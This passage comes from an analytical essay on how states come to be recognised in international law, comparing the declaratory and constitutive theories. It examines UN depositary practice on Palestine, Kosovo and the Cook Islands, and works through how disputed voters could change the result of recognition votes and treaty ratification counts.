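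On that picture, the electorate for a quorum would be whoever already takes part in diplomacy with the others. The Hague conferences worked roughly this way. China, Persia and Siam attended, and the 1907 conference produced thirteen conventions, so states that Oppenheim placed partly outside the family of nations helped make its law. But states can take part to different degrees, while a list of voters must either include a state or leave it out. Taiwan's most important backer, for example, has no formal diplomatic relations with it.

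### Facts, and who finds them

Chen holds the declaratory view, so he rejects the first claim for all states, old and new. In his view, existing in fact is enough to bring a state under international law. France did not need another state to recognise it, and neither did the United States or any state since, so the regress never starts.

Chen argues for this mainly by drawing out the consequences of the constitutive view. Oppenheim holds that an unrecognised state exists but that international law takes no notice of it. Chen asks in what sense it exists. Oppenheim defines sovereignty as independence from every other earthly authority, and to be independent is to stand in a certain relation to other states. Chen therefore thinks that a sovereign state outside international law is a contradiction in terms. This argument seems too quick. An island may be independent in fact because nobody has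 invaded it, without having any *right* to be left alone. Kilibarda's distinction between the state as a material fact and the state as a legal person is enough to answer Chen's objection.

Chen's example of a civil war is more awkward for the constitutive view. Suppose that rebels hold part of a country and other states recognise them as a belligerent, a party to the war with rights under the laws of war. They can set up prize courts, which rule on captured ships, and other states must respect the rulings. Then the rebels win and found a state. On the constitutive view, they lose their legal standing until another state recognises the new one, so they have fewer rights after winning than they had during the war. The people who live there also lose the protection that international law gave them as part of the old state, just because they have reorganised themselves.

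Chen finds it equally odd that Oppenheim's side treats protectorates and vassal states, which by definition lack full independence, as legal persons for some purposes, but denies that status to a fully independent state that nobody has recognised. All of these cases suggest that a state can have legal standing before it is recognised, which would explain how the first states could have it when there were no other states to recognise them.

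Chen acknowledges that the declaratory view is valid only if there is a body of law that doesn't rest on the consent of states. He then has to explain where the first law came from, instead of who recognised the first states. As evidence that such a law exists, he cites the statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice, which required the judges to apply general principles of law as well as treaties and custom. J. L. Brierly, under whom Chen worked at Oxford, took this to mean that international law contains more than the rules states have agreed to. He may well be right, but the statute's phrase is "general principles of law recognized by civilized nations", so a judge who follows it to the letter still has to know which nations are civilised.

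If Chen is right about the law, he answers the historical question, because France could have met the criteria for statehood in 1600 without anybody checking. But a quorum also needs an official answer that everyone counting the votes will rely on, and he doesn't offer one. A vote of states in 1780 would have had to settle whether the United States counted. France had recognised it two years earlier, but Britain was still fighting to get it back. Oppenheim's test for a breakaway state is whether it has established itself safely and permanently, which it can show if the parent state is defeated, stops trying to reconquer it, or is apparently unable to do so. He considers France's recognition premature but concedes that no hard-and-fast rule fixes the right moment. In 1780 nobody knew whether Britain would win, and the two governments with the most information were on opposite sides of the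 war.

Chen knew that judging is a problem in practice. He complains that in cases about unrecognised governments, courts have to accept their own government's statement of the international facts as conclusive. Governments are generally guided by policy, and they sometimes make these statements ambiguous on purpose. He suggests that, at least in private lawsuits, courts should treat the matter as an ordinary question of fact. This works inside one country because everybody there accepts the same courts. Between states, somebody would have to choose the court, and that would again raise the question of which states get a say. Hersch Lauterpacht's proposal that states have a legal duty to recognise any entity that qualifies doesn't help either, because the existing states would still judge who qualifies.

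Grzybowski (2019), in *The paradox of state identification*, argues that even an honest and well-informed judge couldn't simply apply the criteria. He is responding to scholars of de facto states, places such as Somaliland that govern themselves without much recognition. These scholars propose to identify states by how effectively they govern. Grzybowski argues that this is no more conclusive than counting recognitions, because every way of identifying states is "essentially indeterminate". The state system consists of states, but being a state presupposes a state system, so neither can serve as a fixed point from which to identify the other. Appeals to facts, political decisions and legal norms can't settle the matter, even together.

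One of the Montevideo criteria for statehood is the capacity to enter into relations with *other states*, so a judge who applies it needs some idea of which entities those are. The criteria of territory and government raise a similar problem less obviously. A territory has borders with its neighbours, and whether a government is in control often depends on whether we regard its rival as a foreign power or as the legitimate authority. If Abkhazia is a state, the Russian troops there are the guests of an ally. If it isn't, they are occupying part of Georgia, and what the judge took for an independent government may look like part of the occupation.

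"Essentially indeterminate" is still a strong claim. Nobody doubts that Brazil is a state, and it meets every plausible version of the criteria. Grzybowski could answer that we agree about Brazil because of its secure place among other states, not because of any independent test. This answer is more convincing for disputed cases, where the criteria don't settle the question, than for Brazil. Bartelson makes a related point, that actors must be able to tell one kind of thing from another before they can recognise anything.

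Grzybowski accepts the circle rather than trying to repair it. He thinks every attempt to decide whether a contested place is a state makes it seem more natural for political claims to be claims to statehood, which helps to maintain the present order. On his account, no states existed before there was a system of them, so there was no first state to recognise and there is no regress.

The self-confirming lists in the voting model have the same structure, since each member holds its place because of the others' votes. If Grzybowski is right, more careful criteria will not settle which of two such lists is the true one. Whoever designs a quorum would do better to choose an electorate openly and defend the choice on other grounds, such as fairness or peace.

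### Accounts that use both ideas

Erman (2013), in *The recognitive practices of declaring and constituting statehood*, proposes that recognition both declares and constitutes statehood. Chen, who opposed the constitutive view, had already gone some way in this direction. In his account, a state that recognises another reports the fact that it is a state and also signals that it intends to have political dealings with it. The recognising state can later change its mind about those dealings, but this doesn't undo the other's statehood.

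The combined view removes only part of the regress. Declaring that a state exists creates no regress, because anybody can report a fact, whatever their own legal status. A shipwrecked sailor could have reported truthfully that the French had a king, a territory and an army. Constituting a state still seems to create one, because a person who confers a status normally needs some authority to do so. Removing the rest of the regress requires one of the other answers, for example that the first states conferred standing on one another at the same time.

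If acceptances are evidence that a place functions as a state, then Taiwan's recognition of Kosovo is some evidence even if Taiwan isn't a state, and so is a report by a competent journalist. If acceptances confer statehood, the journalist's opinion is irrelevant, and Taiwan's counts only if Taiwan belongs on the list of voters. People who like the idea of a quorum because thirty governments are unlikely to be wrong are treating acceptances as evidence. But recognition granted in return for money, as Nauru's reportedly has been, is weak evidence, and thirty allies that follow the same great power don't provide thirty independent judgments.

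Kilibarda's mixed theory applies the two ideas to different situations. He thinks lawyers will probably never resolve whether a state is recognised because it is a state, or is a state because it is recognised. He instead asks the narrower question of whether state B is legally obliged to treat A as a state. If it is, A's statehood is "opposable" to B.

His general rule is that A's statehood is opposable to B only if B has recognised A. Recognition is then constitutive, but only between the two of them. The exception is when a special rule of international law obliges B to treat A as a state anyway, in which case recognition merely declares what already holds. In practice, the exception is more common than the rule. UN membership is his main example. After Bangladesh broke away from Pakistan and joined the UN, he argues, the UN Charter required Pakistan to treat it as a state, whether or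 not Pakistan had recognised it. By the same reasoning, Croatia's statehood was opposable to Bhutan for more than thirty years before Bhutan recognised it.

A right to statehood under the principle of self-determination, the right of peoples to decide their own political status, could be another special rule. If a breakaway territory has neither that right, nor a seat in the UN or a similar body, nor the consent of the state it left, its statehood is opposable only to states that recognise it, meaning only they have to treat it as a state. Kosovo lacks Serbia's consent and a UN seat. Unless its people had a right to independence, Kenya had to treat it as a state only after recognising it in 2025, and Spain, which hasn't recognised it, still doesn't have to.

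The general rule avoids the regress much as Anzilotti's agreement does. When B recognises A, B mainly takes on obligations of its own, so it doesn't need the power to make A a state for the whole world. But B must be capable of having legal obligations, and defenders of the theory have to assume that the first states were. Under the special rules, the same question arises about whoever made the rules, because treaties and customs are the work of states. Their advantage over the other answers is that nobody has to prove that the whole world agreed on a list of states. Pakistan's obligation to Bangladesh, for example, rested on Pakistan's own consent to the Charter when it joined the UN.

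A recognition quorum could use the same device. Suppose a group of states signed a treaty under which all of them must treat an entity as a state once thirty of them have recognised it. The quorum would then be a special rule in Kilibarda's sense. Its electorate would be the parties to the treaty, and it would bind only them. The parties could name the first signatories in a founding list. But if the treaty were open to "all states", as many are, they would need a way to decide who may sign.

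Without a treaty of this kind, the theory is of little use for defining a quorum, because it describes relations between pairs of states. Gândul reports that 110 states have recognised Kosovo. Under the theory, those 110 have to treat it as a state, but we can't infer anything about the remaining UN members. Kilibarda accepts that opposability loses its meaning when a question isn't between two states. He gives the example of whether unrecognised states can help to create customary international law, which he thinks current law doesn't answer. So if a recognition quorum ever developed through custom, nobody could say for certain whose practice had created it.

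## How do the UN and treaty offices decide who is a state?

Many treaties are open to "all States", and somebody has to decide who may join them. The job falls first to the depositary, the office that keeps a treaty, receives ratifications and announces when enough have arrived. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary of more than 500 treaties, and the lawyers of the UN's Treaty Section do the work in his name. The *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) explains how they do it. In paragraph 79 they ask how the Secretary-General is to determine which entities are states when a treaty is open to "States".

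The question arises whenever an entity whose statehood is in doubt tries to join a treaty. It sends a signed document, called an instrument of accession, which the depositary must accept or refuse. The depositary's lawyers check whether another body has already admitted the sender, rather than testing it against the Montevideo criteria. If the sender is a member of the UN or a party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, they see "no ambiguity" and accept the document.

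### The Vienna formula

During the Cold War, vetoes in the Security Council kept some entities that otherwise looked like states off those two lists. A state needs the Council's recommendation to join the UN, or to join the Court's Statute without being a UN member, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. These entities could still join the UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the cultural body UNESCO, where no country has a veto.

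Treaty drafters responded by adding the agencies' members to the list. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, for example, is open to any state that belongs to the UN, a specialised agency or the International Atomic Energy Agency, or that is a party to the Court's Statute. The General Assembly can invite other states. Lawyers call this wording the "Vienna formula".

With this formula, a depositary can usually work from membership lists alone. But an applicant has to be on only one of the lists, so the effective threshold is that of the easiest body to join, and the bodies differ a good deal:

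| Body | What an applicant from outside the UN needs |
|---|---|
| UN | nine of the 15 votes in the Security Council and no veto, then two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | usually a four-fifths vote |
| UNESCO | a two-thirds vote |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | a simple majority, with votes weighted by financial stake |
| WHO | a simple majority |

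The formula favoured the West during the Cold War, although it looks neutral. West Germany joined WHO and UNESCO in the early 1950s, while East Germany didn't join either until the 1970s. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003) gives East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam as examples of entities whose statehood was disputed at the time. The formula kept such entities out of treaties without anyone having to say they weren't states. In 1969 a UN member forwarded a letter from an entity that called itself a state and wanted to join a convention on war crimes. The Secretary-General took no action as depositary because the entity didn't meet the formula, but he circulated the letter as an ordinary document.

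UN membership can also be unclear, as it was for Yugoslavia. After four of its six republics had declared independence, Serbia and Montenegro formed a new federation in April 1992, which they claimed was the same state as the old Yugoslavia and kept its UN membership and treaties. That September the General Assembly decided that the federation couldn't automatically continue the old membership, had to apply for its own, and couldn't take part in the Assembly's work in the meantime. But the UN's chief lawyer concluded that the decision neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership.

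So for eight years a UN member had no part in the Assembly, and its identity was in dispute. In 1997 the Secretary-General accepted the federation's ratification of the UN climate convention, which uses the Vienna formula, on the ground that Yugoslavia had never stopped being a member. In November 2000 the Assembly admitted the federation as a new member, and the federation gave up its claim to be the old state. The Treaty Section then had to review everything it had listed under "Yugoslavia", including steps that only a member of the UN or an agency could have taken.

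### Treaties open to "all States"

Other treaties, including several that the Assembly adopted in 1973, are open to "all States" without specifying which states qualify. This wording is broader than the Vienna formula, but it gives the depositary no list to consult. The Secretary-General raised this problem in successive statements going back at least to 1963. He said he would have considerable difficulty if a document arrived from an area whose status was unclear. He thought it was outside his competence to decide whether such an area was a state, which was a "highly political and controversial question". He could apply the wording only if the Assembly gave him a complete list of the states that qualified but fell outside the Vienna formula.

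On 14 December 1973 the General Assembly adopted, without objection, an understanding that the Secretary-General would "follow the practice of the Assembly" and, whenever advisable, ask for its opinion before accepting a document. According to the United Nations manual, that practice consists of "unequivocal indications" that the Assembly considers an entity to be a state.

The Assembly had given one such indication only four weeks earlier, in a resolution of 16 November 1973 on invitations to a conference on the law of the sea, which named Guinea-Bissau and North Vietnam as states. North Vietnam had governed its territory since 1954, but Guinea-Bissau had declared its independence only that September, and Portugal, the colonial power, was still fighting there and had not accepted it. Guinea-Bissau's case resembles that of the United States in 1778, except that France's recognition then was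 a risk taken by one government, while the Assembly's vote opened every "all States" treaty in the Secretary-General's care.

Most indications from the Assembly are less dramatic. It used to note with satisfaction that a colony had become independent, as it did for Brunei, and the Secretary-General considered this enough to treat the former colony as a state. He also follows negative indications. He refuses treaty documents from Taiwan because the Assembly decided in 1971 that the Beijing government's representatives are the only legitimate ones for China at the UN. That resolution is about who represents China and doesn't mention Taiwan by name, so using it to exclude Taiwan is an interpretation, though one that Beijing strongly supports.

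Under this procedure, UN members decide which states can join treaties that non-members have also joined. Switzerland didn't join the UN until 2002, so for decades it was a party to many of these treaties but had no vote when the Assembly decided which other states could join them.

Recognition by individual states carries surprisingly little weight. In the 1990s, an entity that had emerged from Yugoslavia (the manual doesn't name it) asked for consultative status at the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which would have let it join the Commission's treaties, including one on standards for vehicle parts. A number of states had already recognised it. But the Commission had no authority to decide who is a state, and the body above it had promised to follow the Assembly's practice. The entity was outside the UN and didn't meet the Assembly's "all States" test, so it could not get consultative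 status.

The Secretary-General's reply to two liberation movements, given in the manual, makes the reason clearer. They had asked about joining the International Coffee Organization, and he answered that he couldn't recognise a government himself. He needed recognition "by the members of the international community", meaning action by a political organ of the UN or one of its specialised agencies. Thirty separate recognitions don't amount to such an action, so this is not a quorum of the "30 acceptances" kind. A single vote can be enough, even if some of the governments voting in favour have never recognised the entity.

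Drafters can also avoid the word "state". In the 1960s Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, tried to join a sugar agreement that was open to any government invited to an earlier conference. The Secretary-General was certain that the colony wasn't an independent state, but colonial governments had joined commodity agreements before, so he left the decision to the council that ran the agreement. Hong Kong was also a party to the world's main trade agreement while it was still a British colony. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is open to "all States" and to other listed parties, including certain self-governing territories. Drafters could define a quorum's voters in the same way, for example as everyone invited to a given conference, but someone would then have to decide whom to invite.

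### From a health vote to statehood

The Cook Islands, in the South Pacific, govern themselves, but when the question of their status came up, New Zealand was responsible for their foreign affairs and defence. In 1965 the Assembly had promised to help their people towards full independence "at a future date", which implied that they were not yet fully independent. The Secretary-General therefore kept them out of treaties open to "all States".

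In 1984 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved the Cook Islands' application for membership. The UN Secretary-General concluded that this vote had settled their status as a state, because WHO's membership was "fully representative of the international community". Three other agencies later admitted them without conditions, and they could then join any treaty deposited with him that was open to "all States". Niue, a smaller island with similar ties to New Zealand, qualified in the same way in 1994.

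The printed manual also claimed that the General Assembly would evidently have reached the same conclusion if asked, but a list of corrections at the front deletes this sentence. The deletion was probably wise, because the Assembly's only statement on the islands suggested the opposite conclusion, and the delegates at the World Health Assembly were voting on membership of a health organisation. A government could sensibly want the Cook Islands in WHO so that they could report outbreaks of disease, without having any view on their sovereignty.

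The Marshall Islands, another Pacific territory, belonged to an agency but still had to wait to join treaties deposited with the Secretary-General. They had joined the International Civil Aviation Organization while under a UN trusteeship, which the Security Council had set up in 1947 and the United States administered. They apparently did so by depositing a document with the American government, without the four-fifths vote that most outsiders need. When they asked to join the treaties, the Secretary-General replied that he couldn't act yet and might have to consult the Security Council. The Council removed the difficulty by ending the trusteeship in December 1990.

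An agency's vote outweighed an old Assembly resolution in the case of the Cook Islands, but the aviation body's admission of the Marshall Islands did not outweigh a Security Council resolution that was still in force.

### Palestine's two votes

Palestine gained access to the two kinds of treaty in two steps. In 2011 it joined UNESCO, and membership of a specialised agency opened the treaties that use the Vienna formula, as Sakran and Hayashi (2017) explain in *Palestine's Accession to Multilateral Treaties*. The "all States" treaties required a sign from the General Assembly, which came on 29 November 2012. The Assembly adopted *Status of Palestine in the United Nations* (2012) by 138 votes to 9, with 41 abstentions, and gave Palestine the status of a "non-member observer State".

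Three weeks later the UN's Legal Counsel, Patricia O'Brien, concluded in a confidential memo that Palestine could now join any treaty deposited with the Secretary-General that was open to "all States". The advocacy group Human Rights Voices has put the memo, *Issues related to General Assembly resolution 67/19 on the status of Palestine* (2012), online. In January 2015 the Secretary-General confirmed in the United Nations' *Note to correspondents* (2015) that he had accepted documents from Palestine for 16 treaties, including the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. He had checked only that the documents were "in due and proper form".

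The title of state was enough for the Treaty Section, but whether the Assembly had actually recognised a state is a separate question. Ronen, in *Recognition of the State of Palestine*, notes that lawyers had already argued in 1990 over whether an earlier Assembly resolution had done so. Sakran and Hayashi think that the 2012 vote gave no definitive answer. France voted for the resolution but didn't recognise Palestine until September 2025, so at least one of the 138 governments in favour was willing to call Palestine a state in a UN title without yet accepting it as one.

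National governments that act as depositaries don't have the Assembly's understanding to guide them. In the late 1980s Switzerland, the depositary of the Geneva Conventions on the laws of war, declined to decide whether a document from Palestine counted as an accession. It cited uncertainty among states and said the issue had to be settled elsewhere first. In 2014 it accepted a new document without having to explain what had changed. Britain, Russia and the United States are the depositaries of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Sakran and Hayashi found that Britain received Palestine's accession in February 2015, but they found no record of acceptance by the other two, and the UN's database didn't list Palestine as a party.

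A depositary's acceptance also leaves each government some freedom. The United States, Israel and Canada regularly declare that they have no treaty relations with Palestine. Sakran and Hayashi argue that these declarations are effective for those three countries but can't cancel Palestine's accession for other states. They also argue that states which stay silent take on the treaty's obligations towards Palestine, even if they don't recognise it as a state.

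### Why the IMF hasn't done the same for Kosovo

Kosovo joined the IMF and the World Bank in June 2009. Both are specialised agencies, so under the wording of the Vienna formula Kosovo seems as eligible to join treaties as Palestine was after joining UNESCO. But *International treaty law and contested statehood* (Simentić Popović, 2025) examines only treaties with depositaries other than the UN Secretary-General, such as the United States for the IMF's founding agreement, the Netherlands for two Hague conventions, and Belgium for a customs convention. It mentions no document from Kosovo that the Secretary-General refused, so Kosovo's government may never have sent him one.

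Kosovo would have had good reason to expect a refusal. Security Council Resolution 1244 placed it under UN administration in 1999, and the Council has not ended that arrangement. If the Secretary-General treated Kosovo as he had treated the Marshall Islands, membership of an agency would not be enough until the Council acted, and Russia could veto any such decision. The Vienna formula was meant to get around the veto, but on this reading the veto still blocks Kosovo. This reading is an inference from the manual, but it explains the difference from Palestine better than the alternatives do.

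Another possible explanation is that the IMF's founding agreement refers to "countries" rather than states, while the Vienna formula covers only *states* that belong to an agency. A strict reader could say that joining the IMF doesn't make a member a state. But the IMF had recognised Kosovo's secession the year before Kosovo joined, according to the German broadcaster DW, so it was hardly treating Kosovo as a province. Romania nevertheless stated, when Kosovo joined, that sharing an organisation with Kosovo did not mean recognising it.

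The General Assembly hasn't held a vote on Kosovo like its 2012 vote on Palestine, so Kosovo also lacks the Assembly's indication that it is a state, which would open "all States" treaties to it. Russia couldn't veto an Assembly resolution, but Kosovo might lose the vote.

Which body Kosovo applied to has mattered more than how many states supported it. At the IMF it needed a simple majority and got 96 votes in favour and 10 against, with 32 abstentions, according to GlobalCapital's *Members only*. When it applied to UNESCO in 2015, it got almost as many votes in favour, 92 to 50, but fell three short because UNESCO requires two-thirds of the votes cast. A Pristina think tank found that Kosovo joined no new UN agency in the nine years after it joined the IMF and the World Bank, according to *GLPS*, a summary published by the UN mission in Kosovo (UNMIK).

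Kosovo has had more success with depositaries outside the UN. In 2015 the Netherlands accepted its accession to the 1907 convention behind the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague that helps states settle disputes. Spain complained that the Dutch government, which recognises Kosovo, was not being impartial. The Dutch government held that receiving and forwarding a document is a technical task and implies no view on statehood. But Simentić Popović points out that the legal effect is the same as if the Netherlands had judged Kosovo to be a state. The Court's member governments eventually voted to let Kosovo in by 41 to 24, with 13 abstentions.

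Zyberi, who had coordinated Albania's legal team in the International Court's Kosovo case, defends the Dutch approach in *Membership in International Treaties of Contested States*. He cites commentators who think that a depositary may refuse an entity on its own initiative only if no party to the treaty recognises it, or if it plainly lacks the elements of a state. Under this rule, recognition by one party is enough to prevent such a refusal, except in the plain cases. Russia's recognition alone would oblige a depositary to consider Abkhazia for any treaty to which Russia is a party, and the remaining question would be whether Abkhazia plainly lacks the elements of a state.

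Serbia and Spain wanted the parties to settle Kosovo's statehood before the depositary accepted its document. Letting the parties decide is more open, and Simentić Popović advises treaty drafters to specify in advance how to resolve such disagreements. But it also takes longer. When Belgium put Kosovo's case to the customs organisation's council in 2012, the council decided it was too early to answer. Kosovo deposited its document again in 2017 and became a party that day, over several states' objections.

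### How the UN admits members and seats delegations

All these procedures rely on the UN's own list of members, and Article 4 of the UN Charter sets the rules for joining it. An applicant must be a peace-loving state that accepts the Charter's obligations and, in the organisation's judgment, is able and willing to carry them out. The Security Council must first recommend admission, and the General Assembly then decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Existing members have therefore admitted every state on the list except the founding members.

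The International Court advised in 1948 that members may not add their own conditions to those in Article 4. But governments don't have to give reasons for their votes, so the rule is hard to enforce. Being a state is one of those conditions, and Article 4 has no test for it beyond the vote.

In April 2024 twelve members of the Council voted to recommend Palestine for membership, but the United States vetoed the recommendation. Palestine would almost certainly have won in the Assembly, since the 138 votes it received in 2012 were more than two-thirds of the membership. Kosovo faces a Russian veto in the Council, and its application would also fall well short of two-thirds in the Assembly if every member voted according to whether it recognises Kosovo.

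Under Article 4, unlike in the voting model, members don't have to win their seats again. The UN has never expelled a member, and expulsion would need a Security Council recommendation. In the example of nine undisputed and five contested states, where the five kept winning and losing their seats, the UN's rules would have admitted the five once and left them there. This keeps the list stable but gives a lasting advantage to states that got in first, because an applicant has no vote on its own admission, while even states that joined a year earlier do.

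Under Rule 29 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, a representative whom a member objects to still sits provisionally, with the same rights as other representatives, until the Credentials Committee has reported and the Assembly has decided. These rights include voting, and the rule makes no exception for the vote on the representative's own seat. The rule covers only representatives of UN members, so it helps in disputes between rival governments but does not help a territory outside the UN. In Afghanistan's case, the Committee repeatedly put off choosing between the rival claims after the Taliban took Kabul, and the former government's representatives kept the seat.

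A rule like this prevents a single hostile member from silencing another just by objecting, but it would be risky as a general rule for contested states. In the earlier example of ten undisputed and three contested states, giving all three provisional seats would have let them vote themselves in, while making them wait outside would have kept them out. Rule 29 does little harm at the UN because the list of members is rarely in doubt, and the dispute is usually only over who occupies one seat.

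### Borrowing a list

Organisations that do not want to judge statehood can copy another body's answer. The best-known case is the internet's system of country codes, such as .fr for France. According to ICANNWiki's *ISO 3166-1*, the engineers who ran the system said when writing its rules that they were "not in the business" of deciding what is a country. They took the two-letter codes from ISO 3166-1, a list that the International Organization for Standardization maintains for many uses, including post and currencies.

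*Abkhazia, Kosovo, South Ossetia, Transnistria, My Oh My*, a page by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, explains the chain of decisions that gives a country its own internet domain. The agency that maintains the ISO list of country codes takes advice from the UN's statistics office on what counts as a country. Montenegro declared independence in June 2006 and joined the UN the same month. ISO gave it a code in September, and ICANN added .me to the internet a year later. The four places in the page's title and Somaliland, which the page also mentions, lacked general recognition. None of them had an ISO code when ICANN published the page, so ICANN could tell all of them that the decision was not its to make.

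This works well for ICANN, because its staff avoid a dispute they have no authority to settle and disappointed applicants know where to complain. ICANN calls the standard "impartial", but it is impartial only in the sense that ICANN doesn't control it. A place usually gets onto the UN's list of country names by belonging to the UN or a specialised agency, or by being a party to the Court's Statute, which is the Vienna formula again. A vote by health or culture delegates can therefore decide whether a place gets its own internet domain. Kosovo has had no more success with the formula here than with treaties. Years after it joined the IMF, it still had no ISO code, and the European Commission and many banks used XK, one of the codes that ISO leaves free for users.

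A copied list still reflects the purpose it was made for. ISO 3166-1 works for delivering post and email, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who votes. It has about 250 entries because post has to reach Greenland, Hong Kong and Puerto Rico as well as France. It lists Taiwan as a province of China. Palestine had its own internet code in 2000, twelve years before the General Assembly called it a state.

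Borrowing a list also leaves open what happens when the original changes. ISO removes names based on information from the UN, but ICANN noted in a draft policy (2020) that there was still no formal policy for removing a country's internet code after ISO had dropped it. The Soviet Union's code, .su, still existed decades after the country dissolved. A quorum rule that used a borrowed list would need to specify whether the list is fixed on the day the rule is adopted or updated for each vote.

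It would also have to choose which existing list of states to use. The UN has 193 member states. The Vienna formula adds Palestine, the Holy See, the Cook Islands and Niue, making 197, and there is a reasonable case for counting Kosovo as the 198th.

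## When does the dispute over the list change a result?

Most votes come out the same way on any reasonable list. In the example of the thirteen entities, government G won among ten voters and lost among thirteen, but the vote was close and nearly a quarter of the thirteen were contested. The real world has about 190 undisputed voters and a handful of disputed ones. So it makes sense to check whether the choice of list could have changed the outcome before arguing about it.

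### The margin test

Let n be the number of undisputed voters, y the number of them in favour of a proposal, d the number of disputed voters, and t the share needed to pass. Suppose everyone votes yes or no. The proposal does worst when the list includes every disputed voter and they all vote against it. If y ≥ t(n + d), it passes even then, so it passes on every list. The proposal does best when the list includes every disputed voter and they all vote for it. If y + d < t(n + d), it fails even then, so it fails on every list.

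With 190 undisputed voters, five disputed ones and a two-thirds threshold, the list can change the result only when a proposal has 125 to 129 undisputed votes. Two-thirds of 195 is 130, so a proposal with at least 130 undisputed votes always passes, and one with 124 or fewer always fails. The 190 alone would need 127 votes, so a proposal with 125 or 126 fails among them but could pass if disputed voters were counted and supported it. One with 127 to 129 passes among the 190 but could fail if disputed voters were counted and opposed it.

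The number of possible results in doubt equals the number of disputed voters, whatever the threshold. With five disputed voters, only five of the 191 possible results (0 to 190) are in doubt. The chance of getting one of those results is probably higher than 5 in 191, because governments lobby hardest when a vote is close and can stop once they have enough support.

The range narrows if we know how the disputed voters voted. Under a two-thirds rule, counting a disputed voter raises the number of yes votes required by two-thirds of a vote. If that voter votes yes, the yes side also gains one vote, for a net gain of a third. A disputed no vote therefore matters twice as much as a disputed yes vote. If three of the five vote yes and two vote no, only 126 and 127 remain in doubt.

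If the rule counts only yes and no votes, n should exclude undisputed voters who abstain, and a disputed voter who abstains has no effect. If the rule requires a share of the whole electorate, abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

A count threshold is simpler. If a claim needs T acceptances, it succeeds on every list when y ≥ T and fails on every list when y + d < T. Disputed voters who refuse the claim do not affect the result.

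### Palestine's thirtieth ratification

In 2010 the parties to the International Criminal Court (ICC) adopted amendments that would allow it to try leaders for the crime of aggression, which roughly means waging an illegal war. The amendments needed 30 ratifications. Palestine ratified them on 26 June 2016, and the ICC's *State of Palestine becomes the thirtieth State to ratify the Kampala amendments* (2016) announced that they had reached that number. Anyone who didn't consider Palestine a state would have counted only 29.

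Palestine's deposit of the thirtieth ratification brought the amendments closer to activation, but a year still had to pass and the parties had to take a further decision after 1 January 2017. Opinio Juris' *Implications of the 30th Ratification* (2016) pointed this out within days.

The Netherlands and Chile both ratified on 23 September 2016, according to crimeofaggression.info's *Status of Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments* (2025). Without Palestine, the count would have reached 30 that day, 89 days later than it did, and the year's wait would have ended in September 2017 instead of June. The parties adopted their activating resolution on 14 December 2017, as a timeline by the ICC Assembly of States Parties shows, and set 17 July 2018 as the starting date. Both dates fell after the later wait would have ended, so leaving Palestine out would not have changed them.

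By 17 July 2017, a year before the Court's new power began, 33 states other than Palestine had ratified, so removing three more from the list would not have delayed the start. The parties also made their December decision by consensus, and leaving out one participant would not change that.

For those 89 days in 2016, whether the amendments had enough ratifications depended on whether Palestine was a state. The only reason this had no practical effect is that the amendments also required a delay and a further decision before they could take effect. If they had taken effect on the thirtieth ratification, a leader who started a war in August 2016 could have been open to prosecution only if the list of states included Palestine.

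### Kosovo's three missing votes

Kosovo's 2015 application to UNESCO is a harder test because it failed by only three votes. The vote was 92 in favour and 50 against, with 29 abstentions, according to Daily Sabah's *Kosovo loses UNESCO membership by 3 votes* (2015). UNESCO doesn't count abstentions as votes, so Kosovo needed two-thirds of 142, which rounds up to 95.

Palestine was already a member and had a vote. News reports of the result don't record how it voted, but the table shows that the result is the same however it voted. UNESCO's other two members from outside the UN were the Cook Islands and Niue. The table also includes the extreme case in which all three voted against Kosovo.

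| List of voters | Yes | No | Yes votes needed | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As counted | 92 | 50 | 95 | 3 |
| Without Palestine, if it voted yes | 91 | 50 | 94 | 3 |
| Without Palestine, if it voted no | 92 | 49 | 94 | 2 |
| Without Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue, if all voted no | 92 | 47 | 93 | 1 |
| With Kosovo added, voting yes | 93 | 50 | 96 | 3 |
| With Kosovo, Taiwan and Somaliland added, all voting yes | 95 | 50 | 97 | 2 |

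Kosovo loses in every row. Letting it vote on its own admission doesn't help, because adding a voter also raises the number of votes required.

"Three votes short" is a bit misleading for the same reason. Three votes would have been enough if three governments had switched from no to yes. Kosovo would have needed eight more yes votes, for a result of 100 to 50, if they had come from governments that abstained or stayed away. It would also have been enough if four opponents had abstained, for a result of 92 to 46.

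Kosovo can still win on some lists. If Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue all voted no, removing them and adding Kosovo and Taiwan as yes votes gives a result of 94 to 47, exactly two-thirds. But this list excludes three entities for being outside the UN while including two others that are also outside it. A government could hold those views case by case, but no general criterion discussed so far produces that list. Whether Kosovo loses on every *plausible* list therefore depends slightly on whether a plausible list has to follow some rule or can be any combination of disputed entities.

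Undisputed members had much more influence on the result. Kosovo 2.0, a Pristina magazine, reports that 24 of the 195 members didn't take part and another 29 abstained. The United States, which recognises Kosovo, couldn't vote. It had stopped paying its dues when UNESCO admitted Palestine, and lost its vote in 2013. So Kosovo probably lost a vote because of the dispute over Palestine's seat, although one more would not have been enough.

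How abstentions are counted can matter more than the list. UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011 by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. Palestine received 26 more votes than the 81 it needed, so no plausible change to the list would have reversed the result. If abstentions had counted as votes, Palestine would have needed 116 and failed.

### Two votes at the Permanent Court of Arbitration

Palestine and Kosovo applied to join the 1907 convention of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) at about the same time, late in 2015. The Dutch government accepted both applicants' documents. The PCA's Administrative Council, made up of all the member governments, then had to decide how to respond to objections.

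On 14 March 2016 the Council voted on Palestine, with 54 members in favour, 25 abstaining and nobody against. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *New PCA Member State* (2016) records that the Council "took note" that, in accordance with the Dutch government's letter, Palestine was a party and a member. The United States, Israel and Canada had objected in writing, so they must have abstained or stayed away.

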